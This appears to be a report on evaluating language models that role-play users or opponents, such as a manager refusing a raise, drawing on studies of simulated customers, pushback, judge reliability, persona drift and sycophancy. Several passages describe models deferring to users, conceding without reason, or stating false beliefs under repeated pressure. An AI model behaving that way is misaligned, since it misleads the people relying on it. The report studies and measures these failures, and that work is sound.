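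Special training can close the gap on particular measures. In *OdysSim* (2026), some of the same researchers trained a small model on 21.4 million human interactions. It scored 93.2 for reaction to errors, almost equal to the 93.5 for people compared with one another. The score is made of three word counts, so it doesn't show whether the model becomes annoyed for the same reasons people do.

The newest models may even resist too much. Huang (2026) tested five simulators in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, and four of them, including models from the GPT-6 generation and Claude Opus 5.5, pushed back more often than real users. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that models give in too easily overall, and anyone building a simulated manager has to measure resistance for the particular model and scene.

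A simulator's score also depends on the rest of the set-up. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 73 on the four behavioural dimensions in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, but 57 in the experiment by Chopra and colleagues, which used a different agent and a newer version of the tasks. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the order of five simulators stayed largely the same, though individual scores moved by up to about 8 points. Rankings may therefore hold when the agent changes, but a score from one experiment shouldn't be used as a pass mark in another.

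### What the human baseline stands for

All these comparisons use the human players as the standard of realism. But the customers in Zhou's study were paid participants in the United States acting out an assigned goal, with no real air purifier to return. Like the mystery shoppers who never mentioned a sick pet, they may have left out things that people with a real problem would say.

It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Somebody who has lost a holiday booking probably gets angrier than somebody paid to pretend, so real customers may resist more than the baseline participants did. But a paid participant who wants to finish quickly may type three-word answers and come across as blunter than a customer who hopes for a favour. If both are true, a simulator that matched the baseline would be too calm about serious failures and too abrupt the rest of the time.

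The researchers also used GPT-5 to read each conversation and reject those in which the participant had not made a reasonable effort to follow the assigned part. This is sensible quality control, but it may remove some participants who were confused, impatient or uncooperative in the way real customers are. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

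Human judges can't easily correct for this. Chopra and colleagues asked 16 people to read conversations without knowing who had played the customer. The judges thought the improved simulator was human 80.4 per cent of the time and the real participants were human 80.0 per cent of the time, even though the two still differed on the index. Neither result compares the simulator with customers spending their own money.

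For Martin, the best baseline would be recordings of real pay discussions. If the tester can't get them, managers who have turned down requests for a raise would be better role-players than members of the public. The tester could also give these managers something to lose, such as a bonus that shrinks with every pound they concede. A £20 bonus is much smaller than a departmental budget, but it would give them a reason to refuse that isn't in the script.

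## Measuring whether it gives way at the right moments

A model that plays managers with the right average level of resistance may still resist the wrong things, or play every kind of manager the same way. Suppose half the managers in a company are persuadable and resist in 20 per cent of their replies, while the other half are firm refusers who resist in 60 per cent. A model that resists in 40 per cent of its replies whichever kind it plays has the right average, but its persuadable managers resist twice as often as they should and its firm refusers a third less often.

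*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found a real case of this. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models played the posters and judged every reply. MiniMax-M2.5 accepted half of the replies, just as the posters had, but 43.5 per cent of its judgements were wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. GLM-4.7 accepted only about a third of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent, yet both were wrong about as often as MiniMax.

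Making a model's answers more realistic doesn't reliably improve its reactions either. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. They used three small models that are now old. The models predicted people's answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating how much each message changed those answers were more than twice as large as the regressions' errors. Li and Ji then picked the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. Adjusting Martin until he sounds like a manager could also make his reactions worse.

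### Comparing one reply at a time

By the tenth turn of a free-running test, the model and the real person may be answering different remarks. A next-turn test avoids this by cutting a recorded conversation just before one of the real person's replies and asking the model to write that reply. For example, if a recorded employee has just said that a second hire would cost more than her raise, the tester can compare her manager's actual reply with the model's.

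The method also misses some behavior. Every test starts from a real conversation, so a Martin who would have revealed his limit in his first reply enters each test as if he hadn't. And when a manager has walked out, there is no reply to compare. The results also depend on who wrote the reference replies. Liu and colleagues scored ResistClient's timing this way, but against resistance that another model had written.

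### Customers who did not buy

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen (2026) ran next-turn tests on people deciding whether to spend their own money. The tests used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, all parents seeking a partner for an adult child. The parent paid in 793 of them, and Chen cut these off at the moment of payment so that nothing said afterwards could reveal the outcome.

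The main test used 374 conversations, 193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers. Claude received each conversation up to a point about 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the way through, along with a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. A model judge then placed the real message and Claude's message on a scale of engagement: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias of a reply is

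bias = simulated engagement − real engagement.

One real parent wrote "Busy", which scores 0. Claude, playing the same parent, asked "How much?", which scores 3, so the bias was +3. Chen averaged the bias within each conversation and then within each group.

The average bias was +0.40 for non-buyers and +0.09 for buyers. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 per cent of their messages, and those Claude simulated resisted in 13.5 per cent. The simulated non-buyers were considering a purchase in 40.1 per cent of their messages, compared with 21.9 per cent for the real ones. Claude thus portrayed people who were losing interest as thinking it over. The share of messages in which non-buyers were deciding to buy was 4.3 per cent in both groups.

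The average bias for buyers is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It was +0.20 early in the conversation, +0.28 in the middle and −0.20 near the end. Simulated buyers were too interested at first and then not committed enough when real buyers were getting ready to pay.

### Permission to lose interest

One possible remedy is to tell the model that it is allowed to lose interest. Chen told Claude that real parents can be cold, impatient or evasive, and that it should not pretend to be interested just to be polite.

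| Who played the customers | Bias for non-buyers | Bias for buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, with permission to lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

With permission, Claude's average bias across all customers fell from +0.24 to −0.04. The instruction lowered engagement by about 0.3 for both buyers and non-buyers, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Claude now played non-buyers about right but made buyers too reluctant, which the average alone doesn't show. Chen concludes that Claude had learned to act uninterested but not which customers should be uninterested.

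That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because Chen sorted the customers by what they did later, which the simulator could not know. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the same problem in judging predictions. If you assess forecasters only when something extreme happened, even the most skilful will seem to have underestimated it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating predictions by outcome is enough to cause a bias.

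Suppose 100 parents have had the same conversation so far. Fifty now say "Busy" (an engagement score of 0) and never buy, and the other 50 ask the price (a score of 3) and later pay. A perfect simulator would give each reply half the time, so its average engagement would be 1.5. Its bias would be +1.5 for the non-buyers and −1.5 for the buyers, so Chen's measure would show a difference of 3 even though the simulator is perfect.

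Claude's results show this pattern when it is allowed to lose interest, with a positive bias for non-buyers, a negative bias for buyers and an average near zero. Claude may have missed signs of which customers were losing interest, or the earlier messages may not have contained any. The same problem affects Chen's finding that the difference between the groups grew from 0.05 early in the conversation to 0.71 near the end. A customer's next message reveals more about the outcome as payment gets closer, so hindsight matters more.

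The finding that Claude resisted too little holds despite this objection. If you weight buyers and non-buyers by their shares of all 2,790 conversations, real customers resisted in about 22.5 per cent of their messages and simulated ones in about 13.5 per cent. A perfect simulator would have matched the real figure even without information about who would buy.

There is separate evidence that a general change to the prompt can replace one kind of error with another without reducing the total. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, the models judged the same replies again as outside observers, predicting whether the poster would be persuaded. All eight became harder to convince. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6 per cent of its judgements and wrongly rejected one in 8.0 per cent. When it judged as an observer, those rates were 8.6 and 38.2 per cent, so its total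 error rate hardly changed.

### What the sales agent had just done

Sorting replies by what came before them avoids the hindsight problem, because it uses only information the simulator had when it replied. Chen sorted 595 messages this way, using a model to label the sales agent's move before each one.

| The agent's previous move | Resisting, real | Resisting, simulated | Considering, real | Considering, simulated |
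|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question | 10.6% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Pitched the service | 11.8% | 5.6% | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Pushed to close the sale | 18.9% | 10.7% | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Built rapport | 21.1% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Answered an objection | 31.9% | 29.8% | 26.6% | 43.6% |
| Reassured the customer | 40.3% | 29.9% | 13.4% | 14.9% |

The biggest error came after a pitch, when simulated customers considered buying 75 per cent of the time and real ones 45 per cent. Someone who practised on these customers would think pitching works much better than it does. If Martin replied "let me think about it" whenever Dana listed her achievements, she might similarly learn to keep listing them.

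Chen argues that the distortion is concentrated on pressure tactics (pitches and pushes to close). That is roughly right for considering, although answering an objection also produced a large error. It isn't right for resisting. Simulated customers resisted 8.2 percentage points less often than real ones after a push to close, and the gap was the same after a neutral question. The agent's six moves also rank in the same order for real and simulated customers, from neutral questions, which met the least resistance, to reassurance, which met the most. So Claude resisted too rarely, but at about the right moments as far as the agent's tactics go.

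### Users whose assistant disagreed with them

Huang also sorted replies by whether the assistant had just challenged or endorsed an opinion or belief the user had stated. The main sample was 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A model judge decided whether the user's next message pushed back, either by doubting, disputing or rejecting what the assistant had said or by insisting on the original position.

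Real users pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. A simulated user played by GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1 per cent of both. Huang's measure of responsiveness, the stance gap, subtracts the human difference from the simulated one:

stance gap = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points.

The stance gap separates responsiveness from the level of resistance, so a simulator that pushed back 10 points too often in both situations would have a gap of zero. Huang tested four other simulators, and the three Claude models played users in only about 200 conversations.

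| Simulated user | Pushback after challenges | Pushback after endorsements | Difference | Real users' difference in the same conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 | 11.8 |

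Sol, Sonnet and Opus responded to disagreement much as people do but pushed back far too often. Haiku pushed back less than people, and the sample is too small to say whether its responsiveness was closer to Luna's or to theirs.

Luna's result depends partly on what counts as pushback. After 21.2 per cent of challenges, Luna wrote something like "I meant ...", which Huang's scheme classed as clearing up a misunderstanding. Real users did this after only 5.7 per cent. A second model judged that 19 of 40 such messages from Luna insisted on the original request in different words. Counting 30 to 50 per cent of these messages as pushback shrinks the stance gap to between −8 and −5 points, and counting all such messages removes it. The same problem would arise if Martin said, "What I meant is that the budget is closed," because he would be repeating his refusal in the form of an explanation.

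Users who leave also affect the stance gap. When Huang counted silence as no pushback in a subset of 300 conversations that included users who never replied, the gap widened to −17 points. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, while Luna left more often after an endorsement.

### Correcting facts in character

Luna seems to have reacted more to mistakes than to disagreement. For each conversation, a model judge rated whether the assistant's objection to the user, or the user's view that it endorsed, was correct.

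| The assistant's position | Real users' pushback | Luna's pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct challenge | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Incorrect challenge | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement of a correct view | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement of an incorrect view | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row covers cases where the assistant has agreed with a mistaken user. Luna, playing that user, often disagreed with the assistant. For example, one real user argued that, to an outside observer, nothing ever falls into a black hole. When the assistant agreed, the real user repeated the argument, but Luna explained why it fails.

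This is a serious fault in a practice opponent. Suppose Martin says that he can't give Dana a raise without giving one to the whole team, and she replies that she sees the problem. A model that judges his excuse to be weak might have him admit that he could give a raise to Dana alone. He would be contradicting Dana and giving way to her at the same time. Sonnet and Opus also pushed back more when they judged the assistant to be wrong, so responding better to disagreement didn't rule out this fault.

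Huang tried two remedies. The first showed Luna how real users had replied in similar situations, which brought its overall rate of pushback closer to that of real users but didn't make it respond to disagreement. The second prompted Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. In 360 conversations, this raised the difference between challenges and endorsements to 12 points, compared with 10 for real users.

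Luna still checked facts with this prompt, though. Its pushback fell from 56.6 to 41.3 per cent when the assistant endorsed an incorrect view, but only from 53.7 to 52.0 per cent when the assistant made an incorrect challenge. Luna also left without replying in 13.1 per cent of cases, up from 3.5. The prompt included an instruction to attend to agreement, so the improvement may only show that Luna followed it. Dana could still use the idea by writing that Martin believes his own reasons and knows nothing about salaries outside the company.

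### Too little resistance or too much

Chen found too little resistance and Huang usually found too much, but they measured different behaviour. Chen's customers were deciding whether to pay and resisted by putting the seller off, while Huang's users were discussing ideas and resisted by arguing. A model trained to be both obliging and accurate could easily be too soft with a seller and too argumentative about ideas. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulated customers were too cooperative, which fits this explanation because those customers mostly had requests to make and few ideas to defend.

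A pay discussion includes both kinds of resistance. When Dana says she is paid below the market rate, Martin can dispute her figures. When she says a second hire would cost more, he may have no answer and still not want to see the director. If both results carry over, he would argue too much about the figures and then agree too readily to help. A combined rate of resistance could still look normal because the two errors could offset each other.

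The studies also differ in the people they cover and how they selected conversations. Chen's customers were Chinese parents, for whom a polite "busy" can be a refusal. Huang's users came from WildChat, and the study selected clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, real users pushed back only 8 to 10 per cent of the time. The models also differ, so there is no single figure for how much language models resist.

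Both studies find that models react wrongly in particular situations. Chen's simulated customers were far too interested after a pitch, and Luna argued with people who agreed with it. However, hindsight weakens Chen's evidence that the errors fall on the wrong customers, and some of Huang's simulators reacted to disagreement much as people did.

Neither study is a direct guide to how managers behave. The real people in both were talking to an AI, which they could ignore or contradict without consequences. A manager has to work with Dana the next day, which might make him more polite, more evasive or more willing to compromise.

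### How far to trust a model judge

A model judge labelled the replies in both studies, so its mistakes could look like mistakes by the simulators. Huang used GPT-6.1 Sol and checked it against Claude Opus 5.5. Their agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose each judge labels 20 per cent of replies as pushback. They would agree on 68 per cent of replies by luck alone. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, then

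kappa = (90 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.69.

Two judges can agree and still miss the same disagreements. Huang's judge detected only about 45 per cent of the known disagreements in a public set of conversations. It also missed 4 of 20 short messages in which a real user sent a challenged request again. If a judge misses curt pushback, and people are curter than models, it will make real users look more agreeable than they are. Some of the excess pushback that Huang found in simulators could come from this error.

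Chen's judge could have made the opposite mistake. A parent who writes "Busy" may be refusing or may just be busy. A judge that reads every curt message as resistance would overestimate how much real customers resist and make the simulated ones look too compliant. Curt messages could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Nobody has checked this, because neither study had people label replies under its own scheme.

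A judge from another model family is a useful check. When Chen replaced the original judge with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 150 conversations, the difference in bias between non-buyers and buyers was 0.35, close to the original 0.30. But the bias itself was larger in both groups, at 0.56 for non-buyers and 0.20 for buyers. In Huang's study, Luna's stance gap had the same direction when Claude Opus 5.5 judged 100 conversations, but it was +2 points with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, which would mean that Luna was as responsive as people. Results that depend on the judge should be checked against human labels before anyone relies on them.

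Judges are also better at describing behaviour than feelings. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), 897 people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant and rated their own satisfaction after each conversation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a model judge's satisfaction ratings agreed with those of outside human raters at 0.58, but with the shoppers' own ratings at 0.17. The human raters agreed with the shoppers no better, at 0.16. A judge can reasonably decide whether Martin made an offer, but its opinion of how annoyed he felt is much less reliable.

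In a pay-rise test, the people who check a sample of the judge's labels shouldn't know which replies came from managers and which from the model. The tester should then report how much resistance the judge missed in each group. If the judge missed more in one group, that group would look softer than it was, and a single figure for both could hide the error.

### Persuaders who deserve to fail

One way to test responsiveness is to use a persuader who argues badly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. The naive persuader moved an ordinary simulated listener's belief 0.076 further than GPT-5 did, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the listener's belief from 0.027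 to 0.030, while repetition moved it to 0.92.

The researchers also built a structured listener, in which software updated the listener's beliefs according to each argument and the language model only put the result into words. This listener moved 0.069 less for the naive persuader than for GPT-5. Among six persuaders, the naive one ranked second with the ordinary listener and last with the structured one. The researchers did not test the naive persuader on people, so the claim that repetition would fail to persuade them is only an assumption, though a sensible one.

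Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, tested simulated smokers with a deliberately confrontational counsellor. 89 per cent of the ordinary simulated clients still committed to a step toward quitting. The rates were 94 and 100 per cent with two counsellors who followed motivational interviewing, so good counselling made little difference.

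When Zhu and colleagues added rules about what the client could reveal and when, the confrontational counsellor's success rate fell to 0 per cent. The two competent counsellors succeeded 23 and 99 per cent of the time. The one that reached 99 per cent had access to signals from the client's own software, which probably helped a great deal. Without results from real smokers, nobody can tell whether the rules made the client realistic or just hard to persuade for a counsellor who doesn't know them.

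People react to poor treatment, but less dramatically than this. *ConvApparel* gave some shoppers an assistant designed to be confusing and unhelpful. Their average frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16, but their rate of accepting recommendations fell by only 10.8 per cent, which could be chance. Simulated shoppers that had learned from human conversations with the good assistant adapted to the bad one more realistically than one given only instructions.

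A tester with recordings can base the bad behaviour on something a real person objected to. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) did this with 89 recorded sessions between programmers and AI coding agents. One agent was told to repeat whatever had annoyed the programmer, and a second was told to avoid it. The second agent should do better if the simulated programmer is realistic. With three existing kinds of simulator, it won only 51 to 56 per cent of comparisons, which could be chance. With a simulator that tracked what the programmer wanted and why, it won 66 per cent. Given a recording of a manager who bristled at a threat to resign, a tester could compare an employee who makes the threat with one who doesn't in the same way.

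### A strong argument and a weak one

For Martin, the tester can combine the next-turn method with a good and a bad argument. The test begins with a short transcript in which Dana has asked for £55,000 and Martin has said that money is tight. Her next message is one of these:

- **Strong:** "Hiring someone for those accounts would cost far more than the £5,000 I'm asking for."
- **Weak:** "My rent has gone up a lot this year, and £5,000 would really help me."
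- **Repetition:** "I've thought about this carefully, and I do believe I should be on £55,000."

The messages should be similar in length and tone, because longer arguments persuaded both people and models in the ChangeMyView experiment. Using several wordings of each message would reduce the risk that the result depends on one phrase.

The tester randomly gives each of 300 managers one version and asks what they would say next. The model answers each version 100 times in the same scene. Martin gives ground if he offers money, promises to take the request further or asks for the figures he would need to decide. Thanking Dana for a good point doesn't count. In the human data that Li and Ji used, belief in climate change and action on it correlated at only 0.11, compared with 0.39 in one model's simulated data. A real manager may likewise agree with Dana and do nothing, so the tester should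 label agreement and action separately.

All the figures below are invented. The real managers are the same as before, and they refuse a strong case 50 times in 100 and a weak one 90 times.

| Who answers | Gives ground to the strong argument | Gives ground to the weak argument | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real managers | 50% | 10% | 30% | 40 |
| Martin, from Dana's short scene | 62% | 54% | 58% | 8 |
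| The short scene, plus permission to refuse | 34% | 26% | 30% | 8 |
| The fuller scene, with reasons that persuade him | 85% | 5% | 45% | 80 |

Giving Martin permission to refuse makes how often he gives way on average exactly right, but his responsiveness to the argument is as poor as before. In the fuller scene he is too responsive. He gives way to the right argument far more reliably than real managers do, so Dana might expect the hiring cost to work almost every time. The scene would prepare her better if it included a reason for him to sometimes refuse even a good case.

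The responsiveness score is Martin's difference minus the managers' difference. With permission to refuse, the score is 8 − 40 = −32 points. With 100 replies for each figure, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −49 to −15, so the shortfall is real. With only 25 replies each, it would run from −66 to +2, and Martin might be as responsive as the managers.

The managers also have to confirm that Dana's rent is a weak argument. In the ChangeMyView data, purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42 per cent of the time but persuaded the models only 24 per cent of the time on average, although such appeals were rare. If real managers care about Dana's rent, Martin shouldn't ignore it in the scene. The repetition message tests whether Martin yields to persistence. If it works as well as the hiring cost, he isn't responding to her reasons.

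To test whether Martin's description affects how the model plays him, the tester can try two arguments on both versions of him, the one who worries about cost and the one who worries about precedent. The hiring cost should work better on the first, and the point that nobody else has taken over a colleague's accounts should work better on the second. If both arguments work equally well on both versions, the model is playing the same manager despite the different descriptions.

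Before trusting any of these numbers, the tester should check that the test can catch an obvious failure. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing their goals or making them stop too early. Three existing sets of measures caught only five or six of the faults, and their combined scores even favoured simulated users instructed to approve broken work.

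The equivalent here is one Martin told to accept everything and another told to refuse everything. The first should give ground in nearly 100 per cent of replies and the second in nearly 0 per cent, and each one's rate should be almost the same for the strong argument as for the weak one. If the Martin who refuses everything appears to give ground in 15 per cent of replies, the judge is probably mistaking polite refusals for concessions, and the tester should read those replies before running the full comparison.

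## Checking for drift and for deference to the user who wrote the scene

Comparing a strong argument with a weak one tests a single reply near the start of the meeting. The model could pass that test and still have Martin agree to everything ten exchanges later. One possible cause is drift, in which the portrayal of Martin fades as the conversation goes on. Another is deference, in which the model gives in because the person arguing with Martin is also its user and may have written its instructions.

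People often treat drift and deference as one explanation, but they predict different behavior. If the portrayal drifts, Martin should soften over a long chat even if Dana asks for nothing, and repeating the scene should help. If the model defers to Dana, Martin could give in on his first reply, and repeating the scene might make no difference.

### How researchers score consistency

Researchers have scored role-played characters on consistency with their description, with what they said earlier, and with what they said they would do.

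Raters can check a character against its description by reading part of a conversation and judging how well the speaker fits. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After every four turns, four model judges rated those turns for 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, giving a total between 0 and 54. The judges did not see the character description, so they could score only symptoms that appeared in the conversation.

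*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what the character does. In one task that doesn't mention veganism, a vegan character has to choose dinner and passes only by avoiding all animal products. The equivalent check on Martin is whether he ever offers more than £51,500 on his own authority, however careful with money he sounds.

*SPASM* (2026) compares a character with its earlier self. The tester asks the same questions about the character's concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and at intervals during it. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then calculates

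drift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity(answer at turn t, answer before the start).

Two answers with the same meaning give a drift close to 0. But direct questions can miss drift. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models gave stable answers about their character while showing less of it in free conversation. Martin, for example, could tell the tester that he has no money to spend while promising money to Dana.

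The remaining method compares what a model predicts its character will do with what the character then does. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner chooses how much to return. The model first predicts how much its character will send in each round, then plays the character. The score is the average gap between the predicted and actual amounts. If the model predicts $5 for each of three rounds and the character sends $5, $7 and $8, the error is (0 + 2 + 3) / 3, or about $1.67. For most combinations of model and partner, the error was larger for predictions further ahead. The study tested Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which are now old.

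A tester could ask the model what Martin will do if Dana makes the same point five times, and then have her do it.

### Why a consistent manager can still concede wrongly

Martin can score well on all of this and still give way when he shouldn't. He might stay terse, worried about his budget and wary of the director throughout, and then offer £51,500 because Dana has mentioned her rent three times. He has stayed in character and within his limit, but he has conceded for a reason that shouldn't have moved him.

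The opposite mistake is to count every change of mind as a fault. If Dana's point about the cost of a second hire makes Martin reconsider, a measure of distance from his starting position would count this as drift. A designer who tried to minimise drift would then end up with a manager nobody can persuade.

*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, avoids this by scoring replies according to what came before the change. It flags a reply that reverses toward the user after pressure without new reasons, and one that fails to change when genuine new reasons appear. It also flags a first reply that takes no independent position. Without this last rule, a Martin who agrees in his opening sentence would look perfectly consistent, because he never changes his position.

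For a pay meeting, the tester can label whether each of Dana's messages contains a new reason that should move Martin. A concession that follows only complaints, repetition or charm is unearned. Hong, Byun and colleagues measure how soon and how often a model changes its stance in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. Applied to unearned concessions, these measures would show when Martin first caved and whether he later recovered.

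### Evidence that characters fade

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, used a negotiation exercise with 23 exchanges. A training company wrote one version of the other party's lines. A Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on 90 of the company's scenarios, wrote another version in reply to the same learner. Thirty-eight people rated the lines, and each person rated about half the exercise.

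The human and model versions had similar average ratings for overall quality, but ratings of the human lines rose during the conversation while ratings of the model's lines fell. On a five-point scale, the gap shifted by 0.029 points per exchange, or about 0.6 over the whole exercise. A model judge found the same widening gap in further scenarios.

This is evidence that the writing got worse, but little evidence of whether the character conceded. The raters scored how natural, interesting and fitting each line was, and nobody recorded whether the character gave way. Two of the company's designers objected to defensive or uncooperative tones when the context made them plausible, so they might have liked a softer Martin. The human lines also had an advantage because they came from a script for a learner who makes every best choice, written by an author who knew how the conversation would end.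 Lines from an actor improvising against a stranger would be a fairer comparison.

Leins and colleagues provide better evidence of fading, because nobody in their conversations was trying to win anything. The simulated student told a friend, played by another model, about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. The team ran 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models. In most of them, software reminded the model of its character during the conversation.

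| What the software added | Average symptom score at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| A two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The whole character description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| A new instruction about whichever behaviour had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Without help, the score fell by almost three-quarters. It lost 20 points, roughly 8 of them between the first four turns and the next four. The character therefore faded early, although no opponent was pushing and no learner was writing the scene. Some of the fall may be natural, because a real student might describe a chaotic lesson first and then move on to calmer subjects, and the judges saw only the latest four turns. The experiment included no real students for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much of the decline is natural.

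One explanation that Leins and colleagues discuss is that the scene has less influence as other text accumulates. A chat model draws on the whole conversation to write each reply. Martin's scene is a few hundred words long, and after twenty exchanges the dialogue is several times longer. The dialogue also includes Martin's own lines, so one overly warm reply may make the next more likely to be warm.

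The remedies in the table carry over to Martin with some adjustments. Each reminder applied only to the student's next reply, and scores mostly held steady across intervals with a reminder but fell by about 5 points across those without one, so Dana would have to paste the scene in again every few exchanges. The tailored instructions worked best, but they used the model's own behaviour in the first four turns as the target. If Martin starts too soft, this method will keep him that way. It also corrects any large change, so it might push him back into refusing after Dana's best argument. A monitor for Martin would need to ignore changes that her arguments justify.

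### Looking inside the model

Some researchers look for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They find a pattern in those numbers, called a direction, that is stronger when the model plays one role than another. They can then measure that pattern during a conversation, or strengthen it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), Jeong, Lee and colleagues had a model reflect on the same 720 conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant. They subtracted the average assistant activations from the average user activations to get a "user" direction. This direction pointed away from traits such as accommodating and cooperative, though only modestly. In simulated conversations, the user pattern weakened over successive turns, as it would if the model were drifting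 back toward its usual role as assistant.

Strengthening the pattern was a crude remedy. When the model had to predict when a real user would give up, the share of conversations it expected users to abandon before the last turn rose from 48 to 67 per cent, but it picked the exact turn at most 5.9 per cent of the time. The change affected how often the model quit much more than when it quit, as permission to lose interest did in Chen's sales conversations.

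Long conversations do not always bring the assistant back, however. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared three models' default behaviour with their behaviour in 275 roles. Pushing the activations slightly away from the default made the models commit more fully to a role, so that a model playing a lawyer was less likely to mention that it was a language model. When the models began as the assistant, they drifted away from it while talking to emotionally vulnerable users or when pressed about their own nature. The direction of drift depends on where the model starts and on what the other person talks about.

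Some recent models also stay in character well under pressure. In the chat tasks of *AgentPersonaBench*, a scripted assistant keeps tempting the character to act against type, for instance by suggesting "just one salmon night" to a vegan character. Of the 20 models, 15 scored lowest in chat out of four settings. On 140 scenarios that appeared in every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 15.7 points lower in chat than in a questionnaire. But GPT-6 Astra scored 85.0 per cent in the questionnaire and 85.7 per cent in chat, so the pressure had no measurable effect on its overall performance.

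### More chances to give in

An opponent who has conceded by the end of a long meeting may not have weakened during it. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user insisted on a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, for up to 25 turns. The models tested spoke as ordinary assistants and played no character. A model counted as having collapsed when it stated the false belief as true in its own voice. Depending on the model and topic, 0 to 57 per cent of conversations ended in collapse within 5 turns and 20 to 97 per cent within 25. These ranges exclude a model that had only been pre-trained and often just repeated itself.

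These are running totals, which can only go up. A model with the same small chance of collapsing at every turn would also collapse more often in longer conversations. To detect weakening, the tester needs the chance of giving in among the conversations that have held out so far:

chance at turn t = first concessions at turn t / conversations with no concession before turn t.

The results for GPT-5.6 Terra on 100 false beliefs allow this calculation in blocks of five turns.

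| Turns | Collapsed by the end of the block | Still holding at the start | New collapses | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 6–10 | 45 | 75 | 20 | 27% |
| 11–15 | 53 | 55 | 8 | 15% |
| 16–20 | 58 | 47 | 5 | 11% |
| 21–25 | 65 | 42 | 7 | 17% |

Terra's total number of collapses rises from 25 to 65, but it was no more likely to collapse late in the conversation than early on. The easiest cases may have collapsed first, leaving the more resistant ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, collapsed in 51 of 100 conversations during the first five turns and in 42 of the remaining 49 during the next five. Either Gemini weakened or the simulated user found better arguments.

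Persistence isn't always the most effective kind of pressure. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), repeating a challenge worked least well of the kinds of pressure tested on three models. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, two of five models showed less sycophancy in their reasoning when pressured over several turns than in a single turn.

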